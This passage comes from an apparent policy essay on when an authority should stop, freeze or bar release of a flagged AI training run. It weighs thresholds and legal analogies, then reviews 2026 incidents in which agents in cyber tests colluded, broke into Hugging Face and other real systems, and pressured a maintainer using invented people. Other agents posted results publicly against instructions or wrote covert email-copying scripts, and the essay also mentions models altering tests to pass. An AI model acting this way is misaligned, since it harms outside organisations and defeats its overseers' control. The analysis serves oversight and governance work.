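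The threshold is 600 / (0.9 × 20,000), or 3.3%, for the complete stop and 100 / (0.5 × 20,000), or 1%, for the release bar. The release bar costs a sixth as much as the complete stop and provides more than half as much protection, so in this case the narrower order needs less evidence.

The complete stop is better than the release bar only when p, the probability that the model is dangerous, exceeds 6.25%. If the model is dangerous, the stop averts 8,000 more units of harm than the bar, but it always causes 500 more units of loss, so the threshold is 500 / 8,000. Between 3.3% and 6.25%, a complete stop is better than doing nothing, but the release bar is better than either.

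The table gives the expected net benefit of each order, in units. The last column assumes the danger lies inside the laboratory, so the release bar averts only 2% of the harm.

| Probability of danger | Complete stop | Release bar | Release bar, danger inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | −510 | −50 | −98 |
| 2% | −240 | +100 | −92 |
| 5% | +300 | +400 | −80 |
| 10% | +1,200 | +900 | −60 |
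| 30% | +4,800 | +2,900 | +20 |

When the danger is inside the laboratory, the release bar's threshold rises to 100 / (0.02 × 20,000), or 25%. That is more than seven times the threshold for a complete stop, and the complete stop is the better choice at every probability that justifies either measure. An authority that chose the release bar because its evidence was thin would be making a mistake, since the narrower restriction needs more evidence in this case.

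If the authority considers each possible source of danger equally likely, the release bar averts 26% of the harm on average. Its threshold is then 1.9%, and the complete stop becomes the better choice at 3.9%. The range of probabilities in which the release bar is the best choice shrinks from more than five percentage points to two.

The evidence needed for a complete stop also depends on the alternatives. It is low when the only alternative is a weak bar on release, and much higher when a well-designed combination is available. Suppose a third option, an order that combines a freeze, a release bar and a tool cut-off, costs 200 units and averts 80% of the harm. It would be the best of the three when the probability of harm is between 1.7% and 20%.

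### The value of information

These figures make the complete stop look better than it is, because under a stop nobody is allowed to run the model to check the finding. If the order lapses on day 60 with the question still unresolved, much of the harm is only postponed. If the authority renews the order instead, the loss from stopping rises by another 600 units every 60 days.

Suppose the authority stops everything except outside evaluation, and the evaluators reach a reliable answer on day 20. The stop ends then if the model is safe, at a cost of 200 units, and continues if the model is dangerous, at the full cost of 600. The expected cost is 200 + 400p, and the evidence threshold falls from 3.3% to 1.1%. That is almost as low as the threshold for barring only release, although this order still forbids nearly everything that a complete stop forbids.

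Real tests are imperfect, but if the evaluators wrongly clear one dangerous model in 20, the threshold rises only to 1.2%. The harm from those mistakes grows with the probability of danger, however, and when that probability is 30%, the harm almost cancels the benefit of releasing safe models early. An authority should therefore want more than one good result before it lifts an order when the evidence of danger is already strong.

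In decision theory, the "value of information" is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before choosing. At a 5% probability of danger, the best choice in the table is the release bar, with an expected net benefit of 400 units. If the authority could learn the truth at once, it would impose a complete stop if the model were dangerous, gaining 17,400 units, and otherwise do nothing. Its expected net benefit would then be 5% of 17,400, or 870 units. Learning the truth is therefore worth 470 units more than the release bar alone, equivalent to 47 days of delay.

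The answer is worth most, about 560 units, at a probability of 6.25%, where the release bar and the complete stop are equally good. It is worth 17 units at 0.1% and 60 units at 90%, because the authority would rarely change its decision. Information that could not change the order has no value, which is a reason to fix the consequences of each result in advance, as the model order does.

Testing a model without its safeguards also carries a risk. Any harm the evaluation could cause reduces the share of harm that the order averts, so the authority should count it.

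### Disputes about probability and harm

To work out from a test's success rate how likely a model is to be dangerous, a reviewer also needs a rough estimate of how likely danger was before the test. Suppose, for simplicity, that dangerous models succeed in 40% of attempts and harmless ones in 10%. Four successes in ten attempts are then about 22 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one.

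A reviewer who thought beforehand that one model in 20 at this stage would be dangerous now puts the probability at 54%. One who started at one in 100 arrives at about 18%, and one who started at one in 1,000 arrives at about 2%. If the only options were the complete stop and the release bar, the first two would choose the stop and the third would choose the bar. All three calculated correctly from different starting estimates. Several hundred more attempts would bring their estimates of the success rate close together, which is another reason to let testing continue, but they wouldn't settle whether success in a simulated network means danger to real ones.

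Disputes about H are harder to resolve, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate the harm. Both thresholds are inversely proportional to H. If H is 2,000 units instead of 20,000, the release bar is justified only at a probability of 10% or more, and the complete stop becomes the better choice only at 62.5%. If H is 200,000, the thresholds are 0.1% and 0.625%.

Reviewers don't have to agree about p and H separately, because the choice depends only on the expected harm, p × H. In the example, a release bar is worth imposing when the expected harm exceeds 200 units, and a complete stop is better when it exceeds 1,250. A reviewer who sees a 5% chance of 20,000 units of harm and one who sees a 20% chance of 5,000 both expect 1,000 units, so both would choose the release bar. A third who sees a 0.5% chance of 300,000 expects 1,500 and would choose the complete stop,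 despite having the lowest estimate of the probability.

If the harm H is large enough, almost any probability of it justifies a complete stop, and the evidence hardly matters. Someone who includes human extinction in H may reach that point quickly. But the same reasoning applies to a run that no test has flagged, so it supports a standing ban of the kind Scher and colleagues propose and gives little guidance on how to treat one run differently from another. The cost of stopping, C, may also include some risk of the same catastrophe if a stop would let a less careful rival develop the same ability first.

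When estimates stay far apart, an authority could choose the order whose worst mistake is smallest. Suppose reviewers put p anywhere from 1% to 10%. At worst, the release bar leaves the authority 300 units worse off than the best available choice, compared with 420 for the complete stop and 1,200 for doing nothing, so the authority would choose the release bar. If one credible reviewer puts p at 20%, the release bar's worst mistake grows to 1,100 units, and the authority would choose the complete stop instead. Under this method, the argument shifts to whose estimates to include, and one extreme estimate can decide the outcome.

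A more workable division is for legislators or treaty parties to assign a level of harm to each trigger in advance, so that the reviewers of a flagged run estimate only p. The parties would then argue about the value of preventing a cyber disaster before anyone knew whose model the answer would affect.

### Weighing probability against harm in court

American courts have a close counterpart to the rule. A judge asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, has to act before knowing who is right. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that the judge must choose the course that will minimise the costs of being mistaken. A maker of surgical staplers had declared its distributor's contract at an end, and the distributor had obtained an injunction keeping the contract in force. Posner's court upheld it, using this formula:

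P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff, who asked for the order, will win at trial. Hp is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and Hd is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. Both terms cover only irreparable harm, which is harm that money awarded later would not repair. In this case the stapler company was insolvent and probably couldn't have paid damages. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe probably couldn't pay them either.

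Posner's formula counts the cost of the order only when the order turns out to be a mistake, while the rule above counts it every time. With the invented figures, using Posner's formula lowers the threshold for a complete stop only from 3.3% to 3.2%, but lowers the threshold for a release bar from 25% to 20% when the danger lies inside the laboratory. The formula also has no separate term for the share of harm averted, so anyone applying it to a partial restriction should include in Hp only the harm that the restriction would prevent.

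Under the formula, a plaintiff can justify a milder order with a lower probability of winning, because the order does less harm to the defendant. If granting the order would harm the defendant as much as denying it would harm the plaintiff, the plaintiff needs a better than even chance of winning.

Luther Swygert, the dissenting judge, objected that nobody could ever put numbers on these terms, and pointed out that the majority hadn't tried. Posner conceded that the factors usually can't be quantified, and said he was not offering a new legal standard. The formula is still useful for checking an argument, because it shows when someone has defended a mild order as a light burden without asking how much harm it prevents. But Swygert's objection applies fully to the invented units above, and an authority that published a threshold of 3.3% would be claiming more precision than it had.

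### A fixed minimum

The US Supreme Court later insisted on a minimum that does not vary with the balance of harms. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.*, Roberts (2008) wrote for the majority that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, without an injunction. The plaintiff must also be likely to win the case, and the balance of hardships and the public interest must favour the order.

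The case is relevant because the order under review was a partial restriction. Environmental groups had sued the US Navy over sonar exercises off southern California that they said injured whales and other marine mammals. A trial court first banned sonar from the exercises completely. After an appeals court found the ban too broad, the trial court allowed the exercises to continue under six restrictions. The Navy challenged two, and the Supreme Court removed both. One required the Navy to turn off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other required it to reduce the sonar's power in certain sea conditions.

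The milder order had to meet the same test of likely harm as a total ban. The Court considered intrusiveness separately, when it balanced the hardships, and the restrictions turned out to be more burdensome than they looked. Extending the shutdown distance from 200 yards to 2,200 increased the area of the zone more than a hundredfold, and a six-decibel reduction cut power by 75%. An authority drafting a partial restriction on a training run could also underestimate its burden. A limit that sounds modest, such as having a person review every output, might make the model almost useless for some work.

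Roberts also criticised the trial court for not reconsidering how likely harm was given the four restrictions that the Navy had accepted. One of them already kept the sonar out of a 12-mile coastal zone that included important habitat. This matches the decision rule, under which an additional restriction is justified only if it prevents enough of the harm remaining under the others to outweigh its burden.

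He was not persuaded by the argument that the Navy could return to court if the restrictions proved unworkable, since by then it might be too late. A later correction could also come too late for a developer whose rival is close behind. Being able to correct an order later reduces its expected harm, but the developer still loses the time before the correction.

If "likely" means more probable than not, an authority that put the danger at 5% could not obtain any order under this test, however great the possible harm. Two features of the case limit the comparison. The Navy had been conducting these exercises for 40 years, and Roberts noted that this was not a new activity with completely unknown effects. A frontier training run is much closer to that description. The Court also deferred to senior naval officers on the burden of the restrictions. An authority that deferred in the same way to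 a developer's engineers would let the developer set the value of C.

Lawyers disagree about how much flexibility the decision left courts. Before it, some courts used a sliding scale, under which a strong showing on one part of the test could make up for a weak showing on another. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg defended this approach in her dissent. Brown and Fazio argue that the majority never directly addressed the sliding scale, while Akin Gump's *United States Supreme Court Tightens Standard for Preliminary and Permanent Injunctions* (2008), a law firm's note on the case, treats it as rejected. *A Mild Winter* (2013) describes the decision as the Court's first endorsement of a four-factor test, after earlier cases that relied on general principles.

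EU competition law also sets the same minimum conditions for every interim measure. Under Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003, the European Commission can order such measures against a company while investigating it. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to a breach of the rules before the full inquiry is complete. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Intrusiveness matters afterwards, because the principle of proportionality limits the Commission to what the urgent problem requires. In 2019, for example, it ordered the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying certain terms in its contracts with six customers, but let it keep selling chips.

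The European test is easier to meet than the American one in an important respect. In *La Cinq* (1992), an EU court held that the Commission was wrong to require a clear and flagrant infringement before acting. If a similar rule applied to a flagged run, four successes in ten attempts might well count as a prima facie finding, and a release planned for day 56 would make the matter urgent. The authority would then have to choose the narrowest order that dealt with the danger.

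### Stops and arrests

Police law provides the clearest example of a milder measure requiring less evidence. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), the US Supreme Court upheld a Cleveland detective's search of three men because he had good reason to think they were armed and dangerous, even though he didn't have probable cause, the level of evidence that an arrest requires. He had watched two of the men take turns walking past a shop and looking in its window, about 24 times in all. Suspecting a robbery, he approached all three, patted down their outer clothing and found two pistols.

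The Court reasoned that an arrest is "a wholly different kind of intrusion" from a limited search for weapons. An arrest begins a prosecution and is bound to restrict the person's freedom further, so the two need not meet the same standard. The Court formally left open whether police could detain someone for questioning on less than probable cause. Later decisions allowed brief stops on reasonable suspicion, which requires specific facts rather than a hunch.

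Justice John Marshall Harlan added that concealed weapons were dangerous enough that a state might authorise searches on evidence that fell short of a probability. His reasoning is close to the decision rule, in which a larger harm (H) justifies acting on a smaller probability (p).

The case also required that a search be justified at the start and that its scope be reasonably related to the circumstances that justified it, a condition supporters of mild orders sometimes overlook. The detective didn't reach inside anyone's clothing until he had felt a gun, and he never searched beneath the third man's coat. His search was narrow and aimed at the suspected danger. Barring a model's release because of a danger inside the laboratory would also be narrow, but it would not address that danger.

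The table sets out how the four tests treat a milder measure.

| Test | Does a milder measure need less proof? | Fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Posner's formula | Yes, continuously, as the harm to the defendant falls | None in the formula itself |
| *Winter* | No, although a lighter burden helps when the court balances hardships | Irreparable harm and success at trial must both be likely |
| *Terry* | Yes, in two steps | Specific facts supporting reasonable suspicion |
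| EU competition law | No, although proportionality limits the scope of the order | Prima facie infringement and urgency |

### Many small restrictions

If mild orders need little evidence, an authority can issue many of them. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Sibron v NYS Brief Amicus Curiae* (1967), filed in *Terry* and two related cases, made this objection to police stops. The fund argued that police stopped the same people "again and again", even if each stop seemed minor, and that these people were mostly poor or from racial minorities. It also pointed out that each stop could lead to something larger, since the power to stop brought with it the power to search, and a startled person who raised an arm could be arrested for assault.

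The fund was answering Edward Barrett, a law school dean, whose proposal was very similar to the decision rule. He had suggested weighing the seriousness of the suspected crime and the strength of the suspicion against the severity of the intrusion. The fund replied that the scale would be "invariably tipped by the police commissioner's thumb". Probable cause depends on whether the person is likely to be guilty, a question of fact that an outsider can check. Under a sliding standard, someone must judge whether the suspicion was strong enough for what the police did, and that judgment depends largely on their opinion of the police. Justice William O. Douglas, dissenting in *Terry*, also wanted to keep probable cause as the minimum, and called the lower standard "a long step down the totalitarian path", according to the National Constitution Center's *Terry v. Ohio*. Katz's *Terry v. Ohio at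 Thirty-Five* described the decision as a sudden turn from protecting individuals to expanding police power.

A restricted developer loses time and money, which is far less serious than losing one's liberty. But restrictions could accumulate in the same way. The authority might bar release after one odd result, ban tool use after a second, freeze scaling after a third and ban internal use after a fourth. The developer could then do little except test the model, even though the authority never had enough evidence to impose all of those restrictions at once.

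Assessing each restriction separately isn't always a mistake. If each one deals with a separate danger and the costs simply add up, restrictions that are worthwhile individually are also worthwhile together. Separate assessment goes wrong when the protection overlaps. Suppose the probability of danger is 2%. A tool cut-off costing 120 units would avert 40% of the harm by itself, for a net gain of 40. If the authority has already imposed the release bar, the cut-off might avert only another 15%, for a net loss of 60. An official who assessed each restriction separately would impose both.

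Several restrictions together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. A developer with a 60-day lead may hardly notice one short delay but lose its lead after several. Officials who fear blame may also overstate the danger. If they routinely treat a 0.5% probability of harm as 1.5%, each ban on release appears to have a net benefit of 50 units but actually has a net loss of 50.

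One answer is to require a minimum level of evidence for every order, however mild, and more evidence for each stricter step. The minimum could be a written finding, based on specific test results that outsiders can check, that the probability of danger is at least 3%. In the example, this would rule out barring release when the probability is between 1% and 3%, which would sacrifice at most 200 units each time. It would also correct for officials who overstate the probability threefold. If the danger lies inside the laboratory, the minimum would sacrifice nothing, because neither order is worth imposing below 3.3%.

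The minimum probability of harm should be lower than in *Winter*, which requires harm to be likely. At a 40% probability of danger, harm isn't likely in the ordinary sense, but refusing a complete stop would lose 6,600 units.

Above the minimum, the authority should assess all the restrictions on a run together, including any that have expired. A new restriction would need new evidence, and its expected benefit would be limited to preventing harm that the existing restrictions don't prevent. Once the combined burden approached that of a complete stop, the authority would need enough evidence to justify a complete stop. The model order set out earlier tightens and loosens with test results, but it doesn't prevent the authority from issuing a second order on day 61 based on a different test.

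A limit on the total time under restriction, such as 60 days a year for each run, would close that gap. Reaching the limit shouldn't release the model automatically, because the danger may be real and the check may just be slow. A panel that had not issued the earlier orders, and would not be blamed for lifting them, could then decide whether to continue the restriction.

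## Whether the danger arises in the laboratory or after release

A ban on release needs far stronger evidence to justify it when the danger arises inside the laboratory, so an authority has to work out where the harm would come from before it decides which order to issue.

### Four hazards

Misuse after release is harm done by customers or by people who download published weights. It requires users who have bad intentions, or are at least careless, and a model that complies with their requests.

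A foreign government, a criminal group or an employee could steal the weights as soon as the developer has saved a checkpoint worth stealing. A stolen model runs without the developer's filters and monitoring, so theft can lead to the same misuse as a release, with less chance of anyone noticing.

Harmful action by the model is damage that nobody asked it to do, such as breaking into a real company's computers while trying to solve a practice exercise. It can happen in training, in testing or in the staff's daily work, because the model runs in all three and often has tools.

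Further growth in capability does damage only indirectly, by making the other hazards worse and possibly pushing a model past a danger threshold.

Misuse by the developer's own staff or contractors is hard to classify this way because it resembles misuse after release, but only an order that limits internal use reduces it.

### What each order reduces

The table covers the 60 days of the invented example. The scaling freeze is the version that leaves one day's worth of computing power for safety fine-tuning. "Prevented" means prevented while the order lasts, if the developer obeys it.

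| Order | Misuse after release | Theft of the weights | Harmful action by the model | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling freeze | Not reduced, and may come sooner | Not reduced | Reduced in training only | Mostly prevented |
| Release bar | Prevented | Slightly reduced from day 56 | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Safety-only order | Prevented | Slightly reduced | Reduced, but not in testing | Mostly prevented |
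| No tools outside a sealed environment | Slightly reduced | Not reduced | Reduced if the seal holds | Not reduced |
| Complete stop, except for outside evaluators | Prevented | Slightly reduced, unless the weights travel | Reduced, but not in testing | Prevented |
| Complete stop | Prevented | Reduced | Prevented | Prevented |

Four of the orders forbid release, which prevents misuse by customers as long as nobody steals the weights. A scaling freeze can lead to an earlier release. The ban on outside tools still allows a text-only service, and a customer could ask it for an attack program.

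No order prevents theft, because the checkpoints stay on disk even after a complete stop. A complete stop still reduces the risk somewhat, because the developer can disconnect a stored copy from the network, whereas a model in use sits on many chips and many people and programs need access to it. An order merely to stop doesn't require the developer to disconnect the copy. A safety-only order slightly reduces the number of people who need access. A release bar keeps the weights out of the cloud company's data centre on day 56 but doesn't reduce the risk of theft before then. Evaluation by outsiders away from the developer's site adds a copy to guard.

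An authority can deal with theft separately by adding security requirements to any order in the table. Anthropic says it has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and has set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The work began in April 2026, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Neither measure requires a halt to training. The model order set out earlier requires the developer to report where every copy is, and could also require it to lock away copies that nobody is testing.

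The model could still act harmfully wherever it is running. A bar on release allows training, testing and internal use to continue, and a scaling freeze stops only training. A safety-only order still permits testing, as does a complete stop that exempts outside evaluators, and testing carries risk because a cyber test involves telling the model to attack something. The ban on outside tools reduces the hazard in every setting, provided the environment is actually sealed.

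A ban on release or on outside tools lets reinforcement learning continue, so the model can still become more capable. A scaling freeze or a safety-only order allows a little fine-tuning, and both forms of complete stop prohibit even that.

### Four cases from 2026

The four incidents below, all from 2026, show how a model can do harm before or apart from its release. No authority had flagged the models involved, so we can only infer what an order would have changed. None of the incidents involved a reported theft of weights, so they test the table mainly on harmful action by the model.

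In July, OpenAI ran a very difficult cyber evaluation on tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of a model using tools to work on a task. The agents were supposed to work independently. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 made contact with one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

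The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on release would not have stopped anything the company was doing or planning. Axios reported in August that Anthropic has no plans to release its Model 2, so the same is true of that model.

The trouble at OpenAI also began before the evaluation. Agents were contacting one another and reaching the internet without permission during RL in May, and such contact became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model. A scaling freeze that month might have left OpenAI with a model less inclined to behave this way, but it would still have allowed the July evaluation. OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of this behaviour in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was, and the evaluations resumed.

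Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three break-ins mentioned earlier. The company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained access to an outside organisation's real systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation, so three organisations were affected. In the case with the most serious impact, the model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had got in touch with two of the organisations by the time of its report, and neither had noticed anything.

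Anthropic, unaware of the faulty connection, had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. After a longer study, it changed its mind and concluded that its models had been too ready to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and too willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. In a simulation modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

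The change of view affects how far an authority can rely on a sealed environment. If a faulty connection had been the whole problem, closing it would have removed the hazard, but a reckless model may do damage wherever a barrier fails.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used software project and invented people to press its maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert and has found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on somebody being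 vigilant.

If an authority exempted outside evaluators from a complete stop, it would rely on institutes like this one, and running the model would still be hazardous.

**OpenAI's long-running model.** OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the fourth case, which is the closest to everyday work. A limited number of staff were using a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods, and it took unwanted actions that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, then restored it for limited use under closer monitoring. Several weeks later, the company had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

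In one instance, the model had instructions to post a result only on the company's internal messaging system, but it also published it on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other researchers had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The result was a harmless improvement in training a small language model. If it had been dangerous, closing the post would have been too late.

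A more recent case did no damage. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*.

The next table shows which orders would have prevented each of the four main cases, assuming the authority had acted before the trouble began.

| Case | Work under way | Release bar | Safety-only order | Complete stop |
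|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | RL, then a cyber evaluation | No | Would have ended the RL but allowed the evaluation | Yes |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Cyber evaluations in a partner's test environment | No | No | Yes |
| AISI | Cyber evaluation by a public body | No | No | Yes, unless it exempted outside evaluators |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Internal research and evaluation | No | Would have ended the research but allowed the evaluation | Yes |

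A ban on release fails in every case in the table, and an order that permits only safety work still allows at least the evaluation. Evaluation therefore can't be assumed to be harmless, and an order that permits it has to include rules for how testers carry it out.

The model order allows evaluation only in sealed environments, a rule that would have affected each of the three cyber tests differently. It would have forbidden AISI's set-up, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access. Anthropic and its partner believed their environment was closed, so they would have broken the rule without knowing it, though an inspection beforehand would probably have found the open connection. OpenAI had tested and validated its environment, so an inspector might well have approved it, but the agents got out anyway.

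In a case like OpenAI's, the order should also require live monitoring with the power to halt a test. OpenAI was not running its monitors on those evaluations. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires its strictest security for all work on Astra, including training and evaluation as well as use. Astra is a later model that OpenAI thinks may have a critical level of cyber capability.

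### Why the cases give no reliable rate

Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 8% of AISI's runs. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about 0.004%, roughly 1,900 times lower. The model order calls for 500 new attempts at the cyber test over 60 days. About 41 of them would involve an unsanctioned action at AISI's rate, while there would be about a 2% chance of a single break-in at Anthropic's.

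The two rates measure different things. AISI counted anything an agent did on the open internet beyond the scope of the test, while Anthropic counted only break-ins, across a large set of runs in which the model might have had internet access. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) included out-of-scope actions, compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what it had left online, so the nine runs may be closer to one event than to nine. AISI says it "cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is" in other contexts.

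The test conditions were also unusual. In all three cyber tests, the models ran without the safeguards used in the public versions. In a new evaluation OpenAI based on its incident, adding the instructions and software from the public ChatGPT product cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Some of the tasks may also have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. At AISI, a faulty prompt led agents in some runs to believe they could not succeed within the rules, but some agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

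For these reasons, a released model would probably do such things for an ordinary customer less often than the incidents suggest. The incidents are a better guide to what could happen during the check on a flagged run, because testers would deliberately create similar conditions. Testers can still reduce the risk by confirming that each task has a solution and telling the model which systems it must leave alone.

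Other evidence suggests that the published cases are an undercount. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In September, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported far more possible cases, though many may prove trivial. Outsiders can't yet determine the true number. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent researchers would need to search the companies' training data to learn how often similar incidents occurred in training.

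If testing is dangerous enough, a stop without any testing becomes the better choice. In the previous section's invented units, admitting outside evaluators saves 400 units if the model is safe, because the order ends on day 20 instead of day 60. If the probability of danger is 5%, that saving outweighs the risk as long as testing a dangerous model would cause less than 38% of the full harm. If the probability is 30%, the limit falls to just under 5%. This comparison leaves out the value of what the tests reveal, but it shows that containment should become stricter as the evidence of danger grows. The known damage from the 2026 tests was modest, and there is no evidence in these cases that a well-contained evaluation would come near either limit.

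### When barring release is enough

Barring release works well when the harm depends on who is using the model. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public. The model had exposed thousands of software vulnerabilities that had no fix, and the company shared a version with selected firms so they could strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Limiting access this way removes much of the danger and keeps much of the benefit to defenders. Anthropic still divided access by user at the end of August, when selected partners could use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards and customers could use Fable 5, which has them.

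This protection may not last long, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have abilities comparable to its own models' soon. Withholding one model gives defenders some time to make repairs, and the authority should set the length of the bar with that in mind.

A release bar would also suit a model suspected of being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, because the harm would come from answering questions that few people inside the company would want to ask. The authority would have to cover contractors too, because Anthropic's filters against biological weapons failed to run on millions of contractors' exchanges. Large-scale fraud and misinformation are similar because they require far more use than a few testers would generate. In these cases, 40 more days of RL might make the model more dangerous, but the public would be exposed only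 on release, and the authority could test the finished version before then. The bar would still depend on the developer keeping the weights secure.

Mythos 5 also shows that choosing a model's users does not stop the model itself from taking unsanctioned actions. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to it, yet it took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests and was involved in the incident that worries Anthropic most. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources alarmed by how far the models' power was outpacing human control. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

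In the invented example, a criminal could exploit the suspected cyber ability after release, and the model could use it by mistake during a test. Barring release would address the first danger. To address the second, the authority would have to restrict what the model can reach from the day of the flag and have each test watched by someone who can stop it.

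## Whether safety work can be separated from capability work and checked

A safety-only order works only if inspectors can distinguish safety fine-tuning from training that makes the model more capable. The model order set out earlier also relies on this distinction, because it permits 10²⁵ FLOP of safety fine-tuning. The two kinds of training differ in purpose and usually in effect, but they use the same methods, so an inspector who monitors only the chips probably can't tell them apart.

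### The same methods serve both purposes

Developers fine-tune a model for safety with the same methods and chips they would use to make it better at programming. Only the prompts, the answers and the grading differ. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts and good answers, and a program adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely, much as in pre-training. In preference optimisation, each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer, and the program makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In RL, a grader scores the model's own attempts.

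Sometimes the same training examples improve both safety and capability. Suppose a model has learned to make a faulty program pass its tests by altering the tests. Training it to stop is safety work, but the model then has to repair the program, so it may also become a better programmer. A model that ignores instructions hidden in a web page is safer and more useful as an autonomous agent. In the invented example, training the model to stop faking break-ins might also make it better at carrying them out.

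Developers also have a theoretical reason to mix safety work with capability work. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) analyses two ways to keep a model safe while teaching it a new ability, either by adding safety examples to the training data or by keeping the weights close to those of the safe model. It proves that the trade-off improves when the safety data and the capability data overlap. A developer acting in good faith might therefore choose safety examples that resemble ordinary work, which would be harder for an inspector to classify.

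### What safety training does to other abilities

In many experiments, safety training made a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the safety tax or alignment tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which RL based on human judgements made a model worse at translating, understanding written passages and answering general questions. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It found that training a model to reason made it less safe, and that safety training afterwards restored its safety but reduced its reasoning ability.

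These results suggest that ordinary safety fine-tuning is unlikely to make a flagged model much more capable. But the tests measured general abilities, and a drop in translation performance is weak evidence about a model's skill at breaking into networks. The *Safety Tax* result also supports the earlier point that a developer who resumes RL after an order would probably have to repeat much of the safety fine-tuning.

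Developers want to avoid the "safety tax", the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves the weights most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses RL with scores that a program can verify, an approach developers also use to improve coding and mathematics. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects training examples of moderate difficulty, and then trains the model on several such scores at once. As these methods improve, an authority will have less reason to assume that safety training leaves a model no more capable than before.

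The way *SAVeR²* measures the tax also hides any gain. It compares the model's reasoning performance before and after safety training:

change = performance after − performance before

If the change is negative, the tax is the size of the drop. Otherwise the tax is zero, so a model that became much better at reasoning would get the same result as one that had not changed. This suits a developer, who would welcome the improvement, but an authority needs a test that also detects gains.

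Such a test is practical. If the flagged model succeeds in 20% of its attempts before safety fine-tuning, testers would need about 290 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. A low score may only mean that the model refused to attack, so testers should include harmless tasks that use the same skills, such as finding and repairing faults in network software.

### AI systems as safety researchers

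AI agents can now do some safety training themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result on several safety tests, and the agents used the scores to decide what to try next.

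The best methods improved the models on all ten problems, including on a test the agents never saw, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven problems for which experienced human researchers submitted ideas, the agents outperformed the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. But the comparison favoured the agents, because each of the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150 attempts.

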